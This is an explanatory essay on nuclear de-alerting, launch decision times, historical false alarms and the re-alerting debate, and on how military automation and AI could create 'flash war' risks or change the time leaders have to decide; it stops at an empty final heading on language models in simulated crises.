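# Nuclear de-alerting as a model for slowing AI-driven military decisions

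## Why nuclear launch decisions may have to be made in minutes

The United States and Russia keep part of their nuclear arsenals ready to fire within minutes of an order. De-alerting means changing the weapons, or the procedures around them, so that a launch would take longer and leaders would have more time to find out whether a warning of attack is real. Retired commanders and arms-control groups have argued for it for about three decades, but governments have mostly declined. More recently, writers on military artificial intelligence have described a related danger, in which automated systems act faster than people can judge, and some of them propose remedies that resemble de-alerting. How far the resemblance goes depends on how the nuclear problem works, and in particular on what uses up the time available for a launch decision.

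### What it means to be on alert

Alert status measures how quickly crews can fire a weapon once they have the order. A missile on high alert has its warhead on and a crew at the controls day and night. If the warhead is stored in a depot elsewhere, the missile is off alert, regardless of anyone's intentions.

The practice of keeping nuclear weapons on alert grew out of Cold War fears of a surprise attack. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes its history. In 1961 the United States began flying armed bombers around the clock so that an attack couldn't catch them on the ground. It stopped in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland with four nuclear bombs on board. By then its radars could give fifteen minutes' warning, so it could keep bombers waiting on a runway instead. American land-based missiles had gone on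 alert in 1962, but the Soviet Union had no warning system that would let it do the same until the early 1970s. Unlike a bomber, a missile can't be recalled after launch, or destroyed in flight, so the decision to launch it has to be right the first time.

A government that detects incoming missiles can launch on warning, firing in response to sensor reports before the warheads land, or it can ride out the attack and decide afterwards how to respond. Riding out the attack makes sense only for a country with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive the attack and could retaliate. Submarines at sea are the standard example because they are hard to find.

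American officials prefer the term "launch under attack". The State Department says the decision to launch would depend on confirmation from several independent sensors and a judgment about the attacker's intent. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the term misleading, because nobody can be sure that a nuclear attack is under way until a weapon explodes. It is right about that, but requiring independent confirmation is still a real check, and it helped to end the false alarm of 1979.

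### Subtracting from the flight time

Decision time is what remains of a missile's flight after everything else has taken its share. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, put the flight of a land-based missile between the two countries at 25 minutes. (Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who became one of the main advocates of de-alerting.) On the American side, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the warning system needs up to three minutes to detect a launch. Crews then have three or four minutes to judge whether it is genuine, and senior officers brief the president in a minute or less. At the far end of the process, the crews of the Minuteman missiles in their silos need one to two minutes to check the codes and turn the keys, by the count in Blair (2007), in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*.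 Taking the longer figure each time:

25 − 3 − 4 − 1 − 2 = 15 minutes

This is too generous, because someone also has to get the president and the advisers onto a conference call, then encode and send the order. Neither source times these steps separately, but Blair gives the president's typical window as twelve minutes out of a 30-minute flight. If the other steps take ten minutes, the call and the transmission must take about eight. Subtracting those eight from fifteen leaves the president seven minutes. All the inputs are round numbers, so the true figure could be five or ten. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts it at no more than twelve and probably much less.

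Moscow is in a worse position. When Blair and colleagues wrote, American, British and French submarines cruised in the North Atlantic about 3,200 kilometres from the city, and a missile from one of them could arrive in about 15 minutes. The Russian procedure therefore had to fit into less than that: a few minutes to detect the attack, a few for the leadership to decide, a few to send the order. If "a few" means about five:

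15 − 5 − 5 = 5 minutes

Washington would face much the same sum if Russian submarines fired from close to the American coast.

Both militaries have coped by scripting as much of the process as they can. Crews work through checklists, and the president picks from a menu of prepared options after a briefing that Blair says lasts about 30 seconds. General George Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces in the early 1990s, thought these procedures "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". The president can still choose not to launch, but the procedures are designed to get an order out in time.

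### Why planners accept so little time

Nuclear launch decisions may have to be made in minutes partly because missile silos sit at fixed, known places. Many missiles now carry several warheads that can each strike a different target. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). In a crisis, leaders may therefore feel that they must use their silo missiles or lose them.

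That alone would not explain the American posture, because the United States has a large force at sea that does not depend on silos. According to Blair and colleagues, planners on both sides wanted not just to be able to retaliate but to hit the full range of military targets, including nuclear bases, which is about as large a task as mounting a first strike. Every silo lost would leave some of those targets uncovered. In 1997, Russia's General Staff evidently also feared that only tens of missiles could respond after an American attack, because the navy typically kept two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and most truck-mounted missiles stood in garages.

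The chain of command may matter more than the silos, because a surviving submarine is of little use if nobody alive can send it an order. General Joseph Ralston, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in a 1997 talking paper quoted by Blair that the command links for a launch would "become much less reliable after absorbing a first strike". He therefore expected the pressure to decide before impact to persist even if the missiles took longer to fire. But in a 2015 passage cited by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the State Department said that the command system and the submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack. The two positions are hard to reconcile, unless the links improved a great deal in between. If the State Department was right, a president has time to wait, but if Ralston was right, a president who waits may be unable to order a launch, however many submarines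 survive.

### Four false alarms

According to Blair, warning crews have to assess something almost every day, such as a satellite launch, a missile test, sunlight reflecting off clouds or a wildfire. Software has long done part of the sorting, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present systems as semi-automated.

The American military's rules for missile warning balance speed against accuracy. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 rulebook that Hayes obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. For attacks on North America, operators compare evidence from two different kinds of sensor before they judge the threat. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster ones. According to the rulebook, the potential for a false report "can never be eliminated"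 in either case. Four false reports came close enough to a launch decision to become the standard cases.

On November 9, 1979, computers at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet attack. A technician had loaded a training tape with a simulated attack into an operational computer. Missile crews received an alert, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the alarm ended after six minutes, when officers established that the radar sites had detected no attack.

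A failed computer chip caused the alarm of June 3, 1980. Bomber crews started their engines before officers noticed that the warning systems were showing no further evidence of an attack and stood them down. The same fault produced at least one more false alarm before anyone found it. Blair describes two main American alarms, one caused by human error and one by a computer malfunction, which must be those of 1979 and 1980. Both times, the warning crews took eight minutes over an assessment that should have taken three, and their superiors relieved them of duty. His eight minutes does not quite match the six given for 1979, but the counts may start at different moments. A five-minute delay would leave the president only two of the seven minutes worked out for a 25-minute flight.

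On September 26, 1983, data from a Soviet satellite indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Relations with the United States were bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, had minutes to decide what to tell his commanders. The satellite seemed to be working properly, so the procedure was to report an attack. He reported a false alarm instead, partly on instinct and partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. He was still unsure after making the report. Investigators later found that sunlight on the tops of clouds had caused the false alarm.

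The last case is the Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995, which carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crews. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the rocket's upper stages flew much like an American Trident missile, and a Russian computer classed it as one. The electronic briefcase for ordering a launch was activated for the first time in an emergency, and President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his advisers by telephone. According to Blair and colleagues, after about eight minutes, with a few minutes left before the deadline for a response, officers could see that the rocket was heading out to sea.

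None of these alarms led to a launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges that in most such incidents only one or two things went wrong, and that it would take several to cause a launch. It adds that relations in 1979 and 1995 were calm enough for officers to be sceptical. Relations were not that calm in 1983, and the outcome depended on the judgment of whoever happened to be on duty.

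### The quarrel over "hair-trigger"

Critics call this hair-trigger alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* (2014) uses the phrase for any policy that keeps missiles crewed and ready for rapid launch. American officials reject the term. On October 9, 2007, Christina Rocca, the US representative to the Conference on Disarmament, told a committee of the UN General Assembly that American nuclear forces "are not and have never been" on hair-trigger alert. She said their posture gave the president "maximum decision time and flexibility" and that many safeguards protected against an accidental or unauthorized launch.

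Blair published a rebuttal within days. He called the first two claims "patently wrong" and the third misleading. He estimated that about a third of each country's strategic arsenal, some 2,654 warheads in all, was ready for immediate launch, and he said the president's decision time was far from maximal. He also pointed out that George W. Bush, the president Rocca worked for, had campaigned in 2000 on removing as many weapons as possible from "high-alert, hair-trigger status".

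Rocca and Blair were partly arguing about different things. A gun with a hair trigger goes off at a touch, and in that sense Rocca had a case, because a launch takes a presidential order, codes and several people. Blair was mostly concerned with the minutes between a warning and that order, and the numbers support him there. The arms-control scholar Lewis (2007) took roughly this view in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*. He doubted that the phrase "hair trigger" was helpful and noted that American policy was not to rely on launch on warning. But he shared Blair's worry about how commanders would perform under such pressure, and pointed readers to Blair's argument that this pressure pushes the system towards launch on warning in practice.

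### Who is on alert now

Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 ballistic missile warheads worldwide were on high alert in January 2026. Nearly all were American or Russian, and a few were British or French.

The United States has 400 Minuteman missiles deployed among 450 silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. All 400 are ready to launch on minutes' notice, according to a *USA Today* report quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico. US bombers came off daily alert in 1991, and the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* describes them as de-alerted but available in a crisis.

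*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's silo and submarine missiles are also ready to launch within minutes. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, which could allow launch on warning. Vladimir Putin said in December 2024 that Russia's shorter-range nuclear forces should also be on constant alert, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps the warheads on their launchers.

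China's posture is changing. It has long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think it still does so for the vast majority of its roughly 620 warheads, with perhaps as many as 34 deployed. In testimony to Congress for the US Air Force, Gebara (2026) described a policy shift towards launch on warning and said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles. The two accounts are compatible, because China is building the silos and early-warning system it needs to launch on warning but cannot do so with warheads that it would first have to fetch from storage. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that new warning systems tend to produce more false alarms, so if China does make the change, the early years may be the riskiest.

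New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. On November 19 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contains nothing on alert status (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), and Lotz found no timetable for negotiations in it (*Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026).

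## De-alerting proposals, the objections and the record

If a missile takes a day to prepare, nobody can fire it on fifteen minutes' warning, so leaders who receive an alarm have to wait to see whether any warheads land. De-alerting proposals differ mainly in how much delay they would add and whether the other side could verify that delay.

### Slowing the missiles down

Blair and colleagues published the best-known list of de-alerting measures in 1997. Their easiest measure uses the safety switch in every Minuteman silo, which breaks the first-stage motor's ignition circuit to protect maintenance workers. They proposed pinning the switches open, so that a crew would have to drive to each silo, climb down, pull out the pin and close the switch before anyone could launch the missile. They did not say how long this would take, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that crews needed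 no more than two days to disable 450 older missiles in 1991. Blair later estimated that enough crews could disable the 450 missiles then deployed in half a day, and that restoring them would take about as long.

Removing the warheads takes longer to undo. The United States wanted Russia to do this to missiles that were due for retirement, but Russian experts said their country had nowhere to store so many warheads. They were considering other methods, one of which was to immobilise the silo lids. The lids are so heavy that, without the device that drives the hinge, opening one takes a large crane. Another method was to replace the missiles' pointed nose cones with flat-faced covers, which would shelter the warheads but prevent the missiles from flying. A third was to remove the battery that runs the guidance system in flight.

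In 1997 about half of the American missile submarines at sea were already on "modified alert", a lower state of readiness used while they travelled to their launch stations. Crews on modified alert need about 18 hours of work, such as removing flood plates from the launch tubes, before they can fire. Blair and colleagues wanted most submarines to stay in that state.

| Measure | Time to reverse | How the other side could check |
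|---|---|---|
| Pin ignition switches open | Half a day to two days for 450 missiles | Spot inspections inside silos; little to see from outside |
| Remove warheads | Weeks | Satellites can see the work; inspectors can confirm that the missile is empty |
| Immobilise silo lids | No estimate; needs heavy equipment | Inspections at the silo |
| Replace nose cones | No estimate | Inspections at the silo |
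| Keep submarines on modified alert | About 18 hours | No practical check at sea; satellites can count boats in port |

Most of these checks relied on START I, a 1991 treaty that let each country make random inspections at the other's bases. Blair and colleagues also suggested electronic seals that would report over an encrypted satellite link whether anyone had put a removed part back. START I and New START have both expired, so the two governments would have to negotiate new inspections.

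In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) thought such checks would fail anyway. Inspectors could see that a missile had no warhead, but they couldn't rule out a hidden spare. Engineers could clear a blocked silo lid with explosives. Inspectors couldn't reliably verify the safety switches, even with constant surveillance, and couldn't verify the state of a submarine at all. Bailey and Barish were right about submarines. Hidden spares matter less if the other side keeps plenty of warheads out of reach, and the 1997 plan would have left up to 576 American warheads on six submarines at sea. Russia would have had between 128 and 400 on two submarines, so it had more reason to worry about cheating.

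Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to de-alert first, expected Russia to follow, and thought most of the work would take a year or two.

### Changing the plans instead

A government can also keep its missiles ready but give up the option of launching them on warning. It would delete the rapid-launch options from its war plans and train its crews in different procedures. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a later and more detailed version of his case, Blair estimated that the military would need many days to return to the old procedures. He endorsed the idea with reservations, because an opponent would have little way to verify the change.

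This procedural step protects against a president who believes a false alarm. It protects much less against an unauthorized launch, since the missiles would still respond to a valid-looking signal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for example, mentions the worry that somebody could tap into the thousands of miles of cable between the launch centres and the silos.

The Union of Concerned Scientists asked the United States to remove the rapid-launch options and take the silo missiles off alert with the existing safety switches. It was willing to leave submarines on alert, since there is no pressure to fire them early. It set no deadline, but wanted the United States to act without waiting for Russia. Crews could disable all the silo missiles within days, or leave each switch in the safe position after their next maintenance visit. Slower and more verifiable measures could follow by agreement.

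Global Zero, an international campaign to eliminate nuclear weapons, preferred a joint timetable. In 2015 its commission on nuclear risk, chaired by the retired American general James Cartwright, called on the United States and Russia to give up launch on warning immediately, take 20 per cent of their forces off launch-ready alert within a year, and take all of them off within ten years. A later agreement would bind every nuclear-armed country. More than 75 former officials, commanders and other experts backed the plan. In 2018 Global Zero added a plan for the United States alone, which would keep submarines at 24 to 72 hours' readiness and phase out the Minuteman force over ten years. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, from the more establishment-minded Nuclear Threat Initiative, also proposes a ten-year goal, starting with silo missiles.

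### The re-alerting race

Suppose that both countries have de-alerted and a crisis begins. Each would like its missiles back in working order, if only because the other may already be restoring its own. Officials cite this re-alerting race more often than any other objection. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, compares it to the start of the First World War. Germany's war plan depended on mobilising faster than Russia, so a decision to mobilise was in effect a decision to fight. (Christopher Ford had been a senior American official for nuclear nonproliferation.)

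A small example shows how the race could tempt someone to attack. It is illustrative only. Countries A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, with four warheads on each missile, and all of them are switched off. A's crews can restore ten missiles an hour, but B's can restore only two. A has to aim two warheads at each silo, and a silo has a 5 per cent chance of surviving them. (The survival odds come from Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.) To attack all of B's silos, A needs:

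100 silos × 2 warheads ÷ 4 warheads per missile = 50 missiles, or 5 hours' work

By then B has ten missiles ready. The chance that at least one of those ten survives is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

A therefore has a 60 per cent chance of facing no immediate retaliation, and it still has 50 missiles it can restore and use against any survivors. No sane government would accept those odds in peacetime, but one that is convinced war is coming may prefer them to waiting, because B gets stronger every hour. B's leaders can make the same calculation, which gives them a reason to start restoring missiles early, to keep a few secretly on alert, or to fire their ten missiles before they lose them.

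If B also has two submarines hidden at sea with 50 warheads each, it has 100 warheads left even if A destroys every silo, and A's chance of escaping retaliation falls from 60 per cent to roughly zero. The submarines may need 18 hours to get ready, but that hardly matters if A can't find them. So A gains very little by being faster, and B has much less reason to hurry.

Equal restoration rates would also help but would be hard to arrange. The United States relies more on submarines and Russia more on land-based missiles, and Ford cites a Russian view that matching their restoration times is "an almost insoluble task". He also points out that verification can make the race worse, because each side will notice at once when the other starts restoring its missiles. Without verification, though, both have an incentive to cheat. The Pentagon used a similar argument to reject de-alerting in 1999.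 According to Kristensen and McKinzie, Assistant Secretary of Defense Ted Warner told Congress that many of the options were unverifiable and that the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, were highly destabilizing in a crisis.

### Is there anything to race for?

The simplest reply is that a country with no plan to launch quickly has no reason to put its missiles back on alert quickly. Common Dreams (2015) reported an appeal by Cartwright and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who had headed the research institute of Russia's missile forces. They wanted both countries to renounce launch on warning, and argued that this wouldn't weaken deterrence because both had forces that could survive a first strike. According to the article, there would be no race to re-alert because neither country would need to. This is true almost by definition if the change is purely procedural, since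 the missiles never went off alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists applies the same argument to missiles that are switched off, and insists that they should stay off during a crisis, when a mistake is most likely.

De-alerting asks a lot of a president in a crisis, but its physical and procedural steps belong together. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis warn that slowing the missiles without changing the strategy could put a president under more pressure, because the military would still plan to fire early and would need to start preparing sooner.

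Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a straw man, partly because one could already happen. Both countries plan to send more submarines to sea and load their bombers in a crisis, and either could mistake the other's moves for preparation to attack. Kristensen and McKinzie would rather have a race that takes three months than one that takes three hours. They also estimated that if every strategic weapon in the 2012 forces were off alert and one side attacked by surprise, 88 American or 37 Russian warheads would survive in silos. Using Pentagon software, they calculated that the 37 Russian warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities.

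In *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*, Kristensen reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served at a research centre of the Russian General Staff, also thought both countries could significantly reduce alert levels without making a crisis less stable.

These calculations ought to deter any government that is thinking calmly, but the objection concerns one that isn't, or that thinks it has no good options left. Ford cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders understood the danger of attacking the United States but did it anyway because they expected economic strangulation if they waited. Surviving submarines answer this objection better than surviving silos do, because they leave an attacker much less room for wishful thinking.

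### The case for staying on alert

Bailey and Barish argue that keeping missiles ready to fire helps protect them, because an attacker gains little by striking missiles that may have launched before its warheads arrive. If some missiles survive a first attack but aren't ready to fire, a second attack may destroy them. They also see little danger in the present system. Nobody can fire a nuclear weapon by accident, they write, because the order has to come from the president, or a successor, and at least two people have to open the safe that holds the codes. They cite General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, who visited Russian nuclear sites in 1997 and 1998 and called their security "excellent". They also report the view that the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 showed the system working.

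Much of this objection misses the point, because codes and two-person rules can't stop a president who gives a valid launch order based on false information. Habiger himself publicly supported de-alerting after he retired.

Bailey and Barish's practical objections are better. Warheads stored in a few depots would be an easy target for a handful of enemy weapons, and easier to steal than warheads on missiles. Crews who never practised re-alerting would be slow and prone to mistakes, but frequent practice would be expensive. The foreign inspectors needed for verification would look like "enemy agents" in a crisis and would probably lose their access. They preferred more contact between the two militaries, including a hotline between senior commanders.

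Blair's later plan deals with the depot problem by keeping the warheads close to the missiles but separate from them. Half of the 450 Minuteman silos would hold missiles without warheads, and the other half would hold the warheads. Each submarine would carry unarmed missiles in 11 tubes and their warheads in 11 others. Re-alerting would take days to weeks, and an attacker would still have hundreds of separate targets to hit. The warheads would go into depots only after this stage. Even for that later step, Blair wanted exact warhead counts and the participation of all five long-established nuclear powers, because a few hidden weapons could destroy a stockpile concentrated in a few places.

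### Making it possible to wait

Ford thinks both camps fear a real danger. One fears a launch by mistake and the other a deliberate attack in a crisis, and a measure against either danger can increase the other. He would leave the missiles on alert but reduce the pressure to fire them.

Ford's main suggestion is a command system that could survive a nuclear attack, so that a president could wait for the warheads to land before deciding how to respond. This addresses the weak point in the submarine argument, that somebody must still be able to give the order. Building such a system looked hopeless during the Cold War. The United States abandoned Sanguine, a planned network of buried antennas for reaching submarines, because the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than engineers could protect the system. By 2010 the arsenals were much smaller, and Ford thought that riding out an attack might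 be practical for the first time in decades. He also wanted missile defences good enough to stop a few missiles, because a country with them would have less reason to respond hastily to an alarm like the one in 1995.

A better command system is worth having under any policy, and Blair wanted one too. Missile defence is more doubtful, because it can make the other side less confident that it could retaliate. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American missile defences were among the reasons Chinese officers gave for wanting to put their missiles on alert. Ford's optimism also depended on arsenals staying small, which no treaty now guarantees. Because Ford would keep the option of launching on warning, a president could still face the same hurried briefing.

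Brown and Lewis suggest an easier change. The president would order the military to plan and train for waiting days before any retaliation. Some forces could stay on alert, but their purpose would be to give the president time to find out what had happened.

### What governments have done

The largest step came in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. On September 27 President George H.W. Bush ordered American bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines, which took only a few days. A week later Mikhail Gorbachev deactivated more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, and promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness. Neither leader waited for a treaty. Colin Powell, the top American general, also had nuclear weapons taken off ships that year, although Kristensen and McKinzie note that he had warned two years earlier that putting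 them back in a crisis could send an exaggerated signal.

Ford considers this a poor precedent, because "it is easy to de-alert what one does not wish to keep". That is fair for the Minuteman II missiles and the submarines, which were due for retirement, but not for the bombers, which stayed in service. Britain also slowed down a force it meant to keep, announcing in 1998 that its patrolling submarine would need days' notice to fire. However, the United States had other missiles on alert throughout, so nobody has yet tested what happens in a crisis when neither side has missiles on alert.

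In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Blair and colleagues thought this had little military significance, because crews could reload the targets within seconds (other accounts say minutes). A Russian missile launched by accident would have switched back to its wartime target automatically. US Strategic Command accepted the agreement as "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential" (quoted by Kristensen and McKinzie).

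Barack Obama promised during his first presidential campaign to work with Russia to take missiles off hair-trigger alert. His administration rejected the idea in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, arguing that it could give an enemy "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". It kept nearly all silo missiles on alert and left bombers off alert. It also promised to improve the command system to give the president more time, which was close to what Ford wanted. In 2013 it told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. In December 2015 the State Department still gave the re-alerting race as its main reason for not de-alerting.

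States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for de-alerting. According to a 2014 working paper published by the United Nations, de-alerting was one of the "thirteen practical steps" in the final document of the 2000 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it came up again in the 2010 action plan.

The forces themselves had changed little by late 2026, and the Shenzhen declaration does not mention alert status. Under the timetable Global Zero proposed in 2015, the last American and Russian missiles would have come off alert in 2025. The 1997 plan could leave China for later, but China has since moved towards launch on warning, so any new agreement would probably have to include it from the start.

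## How AI changes the time available for military decisions

De-alerting would give leaders more time to decide by making nuclear weapons slower to launch. Artificial intelligence does not change how fast missiles fly, but it changes the work people do during the flight, such as judging whether a warning is real. If software does that work faster, leaders could have more time. But the other side would have fast software too, and the military analyst Paul Scharre fears that two automated forces could begin fighting before anyone had decided to go to war.

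### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he borrowed an idea from the stock market to warn of a "flash war", in which fast interactions between automated systems escalate the fighting before people can intervene.

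On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor's computer program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline from the securities industry trade association SIFMA. The official investigation found that the program was set to target 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price.

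Many of the buyers were also programs, run by high-speed traders who didn't want to hold the contracts for long. They soon started selling, largely to one another. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold a net of about 2,000 contracts while trading about 140,000. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, for instance, its target rose from 1,800 to 3,600, even if no new buyers had appeared.

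The E-mini lost about 5 per cent of its value in under five minutes. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a study of high-frequency trading that day, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety mechanism stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points that afternoon but closed only 348 down.

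A flash war would begin similarly, with each side automating some of its responses because people are too slow. Navies have done this since the 1980s with air defences that can shoot down incoming missiles without further approval once a crew switches them on. Suppose one side's system fires at a drone that has strayed off course. The other side's system classifies this as an attack and fires back, which sets off a larger response. Both systems would have worked as designed and still produced an exchange that nobody intended.

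Neither side could have predicted it, because each keeps its software secret from the other. A military can test its own system thoroughly and still not know how it will behave against the enemy's. A paper on military AI by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called such interactions "impossible to model" (EFF 2018). Trading firms don't know each other's programs either, but they can learn from the market every day, while armies at peace get very little practice against the real opponent.

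People would then notice too late. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's report for his think tank, CNAS, explains why using the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within 13 seconds of the first fault, several automatic safety devices had switched on and the operators had reacted. But the operators, whose control room had some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Engineers call a system like this tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next with little slack in between. An operator with full authority to stop such a system may not realise that it needs stopping.

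The flash crash was slower than its name suggests. Thirteen and a half minutes passed between the sell order and the pause, almost twice the seven minutes calculated earlier for an American president to decide. Traders could have intervened if they had understood what was happening, so a flash war might happen even without superhuman speed, if people can't make sense of events in time.

### The pressure to go faster

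Few officers want to hand decisions to machines. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre said that senior American officers talk of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out, although official policy doesn't require this. He worries about competition. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions were "bad, but they're faster".

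Some invented numbers show why the question is hard. Suppose that in a cyber conflict each move takes one second to carry out, and approval takes a person 60 seconds or a machine one second:

Human approval: 60 + 1 = 61 seconds a move, or 59 moves an hour

Machine approval: 1 + 1 = 2 seconds a move, or 1,800 moves an hour

Even if a third of the machine's moves were mistakes, it would make 1,200 good ones, about 20 for each move by the other side. A commander losing at that rate will be tempted to automate as well. Once both sides have automated, neither has an advantage, and both have given up the minute in which someone might have objected to a move.

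The example assumes that speed wins, which isn't always true. Scharre argues that militaries gain more from finding the best use for a technology than from having it first. He also thinks people are particularly valuable when a crisis could escalate, because a soldier can follow an order like "defend yourself, but don't start a war" and a machine may not. His argument is compatible with using fast machines for narrow jobs such as missile defence while people still decide whether to widen a war.

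### Where decisions are the slow part

The same sum looks very different for a nuclear missile that takes 25 minutes to arrive:

Human approval: 1 minute + 25 minutes = 26 minutes

Machine approval: 1 second + 25 minutes = 25 minutes and 1 second

Automation speeds up the missile exchange by about 4 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in the cyber example. Two countries firing long-range missiles at each other can't have a flash war in Scharre's sense, because the missiles' flight time limits how fast the exchange can happen. Automating the launch decision would still be dangerous, since a false alarm could then start a war without a person there to question the alarm.

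A flash war is possible only in a conflict where decisions take longer than the attacks themselves. Cyber conflict fits best, because an attack can cross the world in less than a second. Radio jamming also fits, as does fighting between drone swarms that are already close to each other. But drones run out, which limits how far the fighting can escalate. Cyber attacks often depend on access that hackers gained long before, so each side may have only a few serious attacks ready, although AI that finds software flaws faster would loosen that limit.

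An automated cyber exchange could still involve nuclear weapons indirectly. If it knocked out a warning satellite, commanders might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack, and they would have less information to check whether one was under way.

No flash war is on record as of December 2026. Militaries have rarely used their automated defences in combat, and Scharre thinks large-scale machine warfare may be several decades away. The argument that a flash war could happen is based on accidents in other fields and a plausible account of how rival systems would interact.

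### Does AI add minutes or use them up?

Scharre also sees a good case for AI in nuclear warning. Better software could give a clearer picture of what an opponent is doing, and could process an alarm faster and more reliably. In the earlier sum for a 25-minute flight, crews spent up to four minutes judging whether the warning was genuine, and the president was left with about seven. If a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions to the person deciding, did the crews' part in one minute, the president would have:

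7 + (4 − 1) = 10 minutes

But somebody still has to check the system's conclusion. If officers spend three minutes comparing it with the raw sensor data, the president has seven minutes again instead of ten. The check could easily take longer, as it did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when American crews didn't also have to consider whether an AI had misread the data. If officers skip the check, the president gets the full ten minutes but may spend them considering a mistaken conclusion.

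Which side is right depends on the kind of alarm. Nearly everything warning crews assess is harmless, and software that reliably recognises wildfires and satellite launches would save them work and leave them less tired for the difficult cases. But when the system reports a real attack, everyone will want to check it, just when the president most needs time. AI is therefore likely to save the most time on alarms that would never have reached the president.

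Software that helps one side find the other's hidden submarines or truck-mounted missiles can also shorten decision time. It would weaken the other side's second-strike capability, so its leaders would feel more pressure to launch on warning, however quickly their own computers worked.

### Perimeter, a machine for waiting

The Soviet Union used automation to gain time without relying on a machine to judge a warning. Its Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", went on duty in the mid-1980s. Leaders were meant to switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and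 radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter and later supported lower alert levels, described the system as a safeguard against haste. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on the leader's survival. This addressed General Ralston's worry that the chain of command might fail after a first strike. Ford's command system, built to survive an attack, would serve the same purpose with less automation.

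The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but couldn't discourage an American attack. Announcing it might have helped deter one. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. But having less control also makes errors harder to correct. The officers in the bunker would have no superior left to ask and would have to decide whether the sensor readings they were acting on were true.

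### Language models in simulated crises

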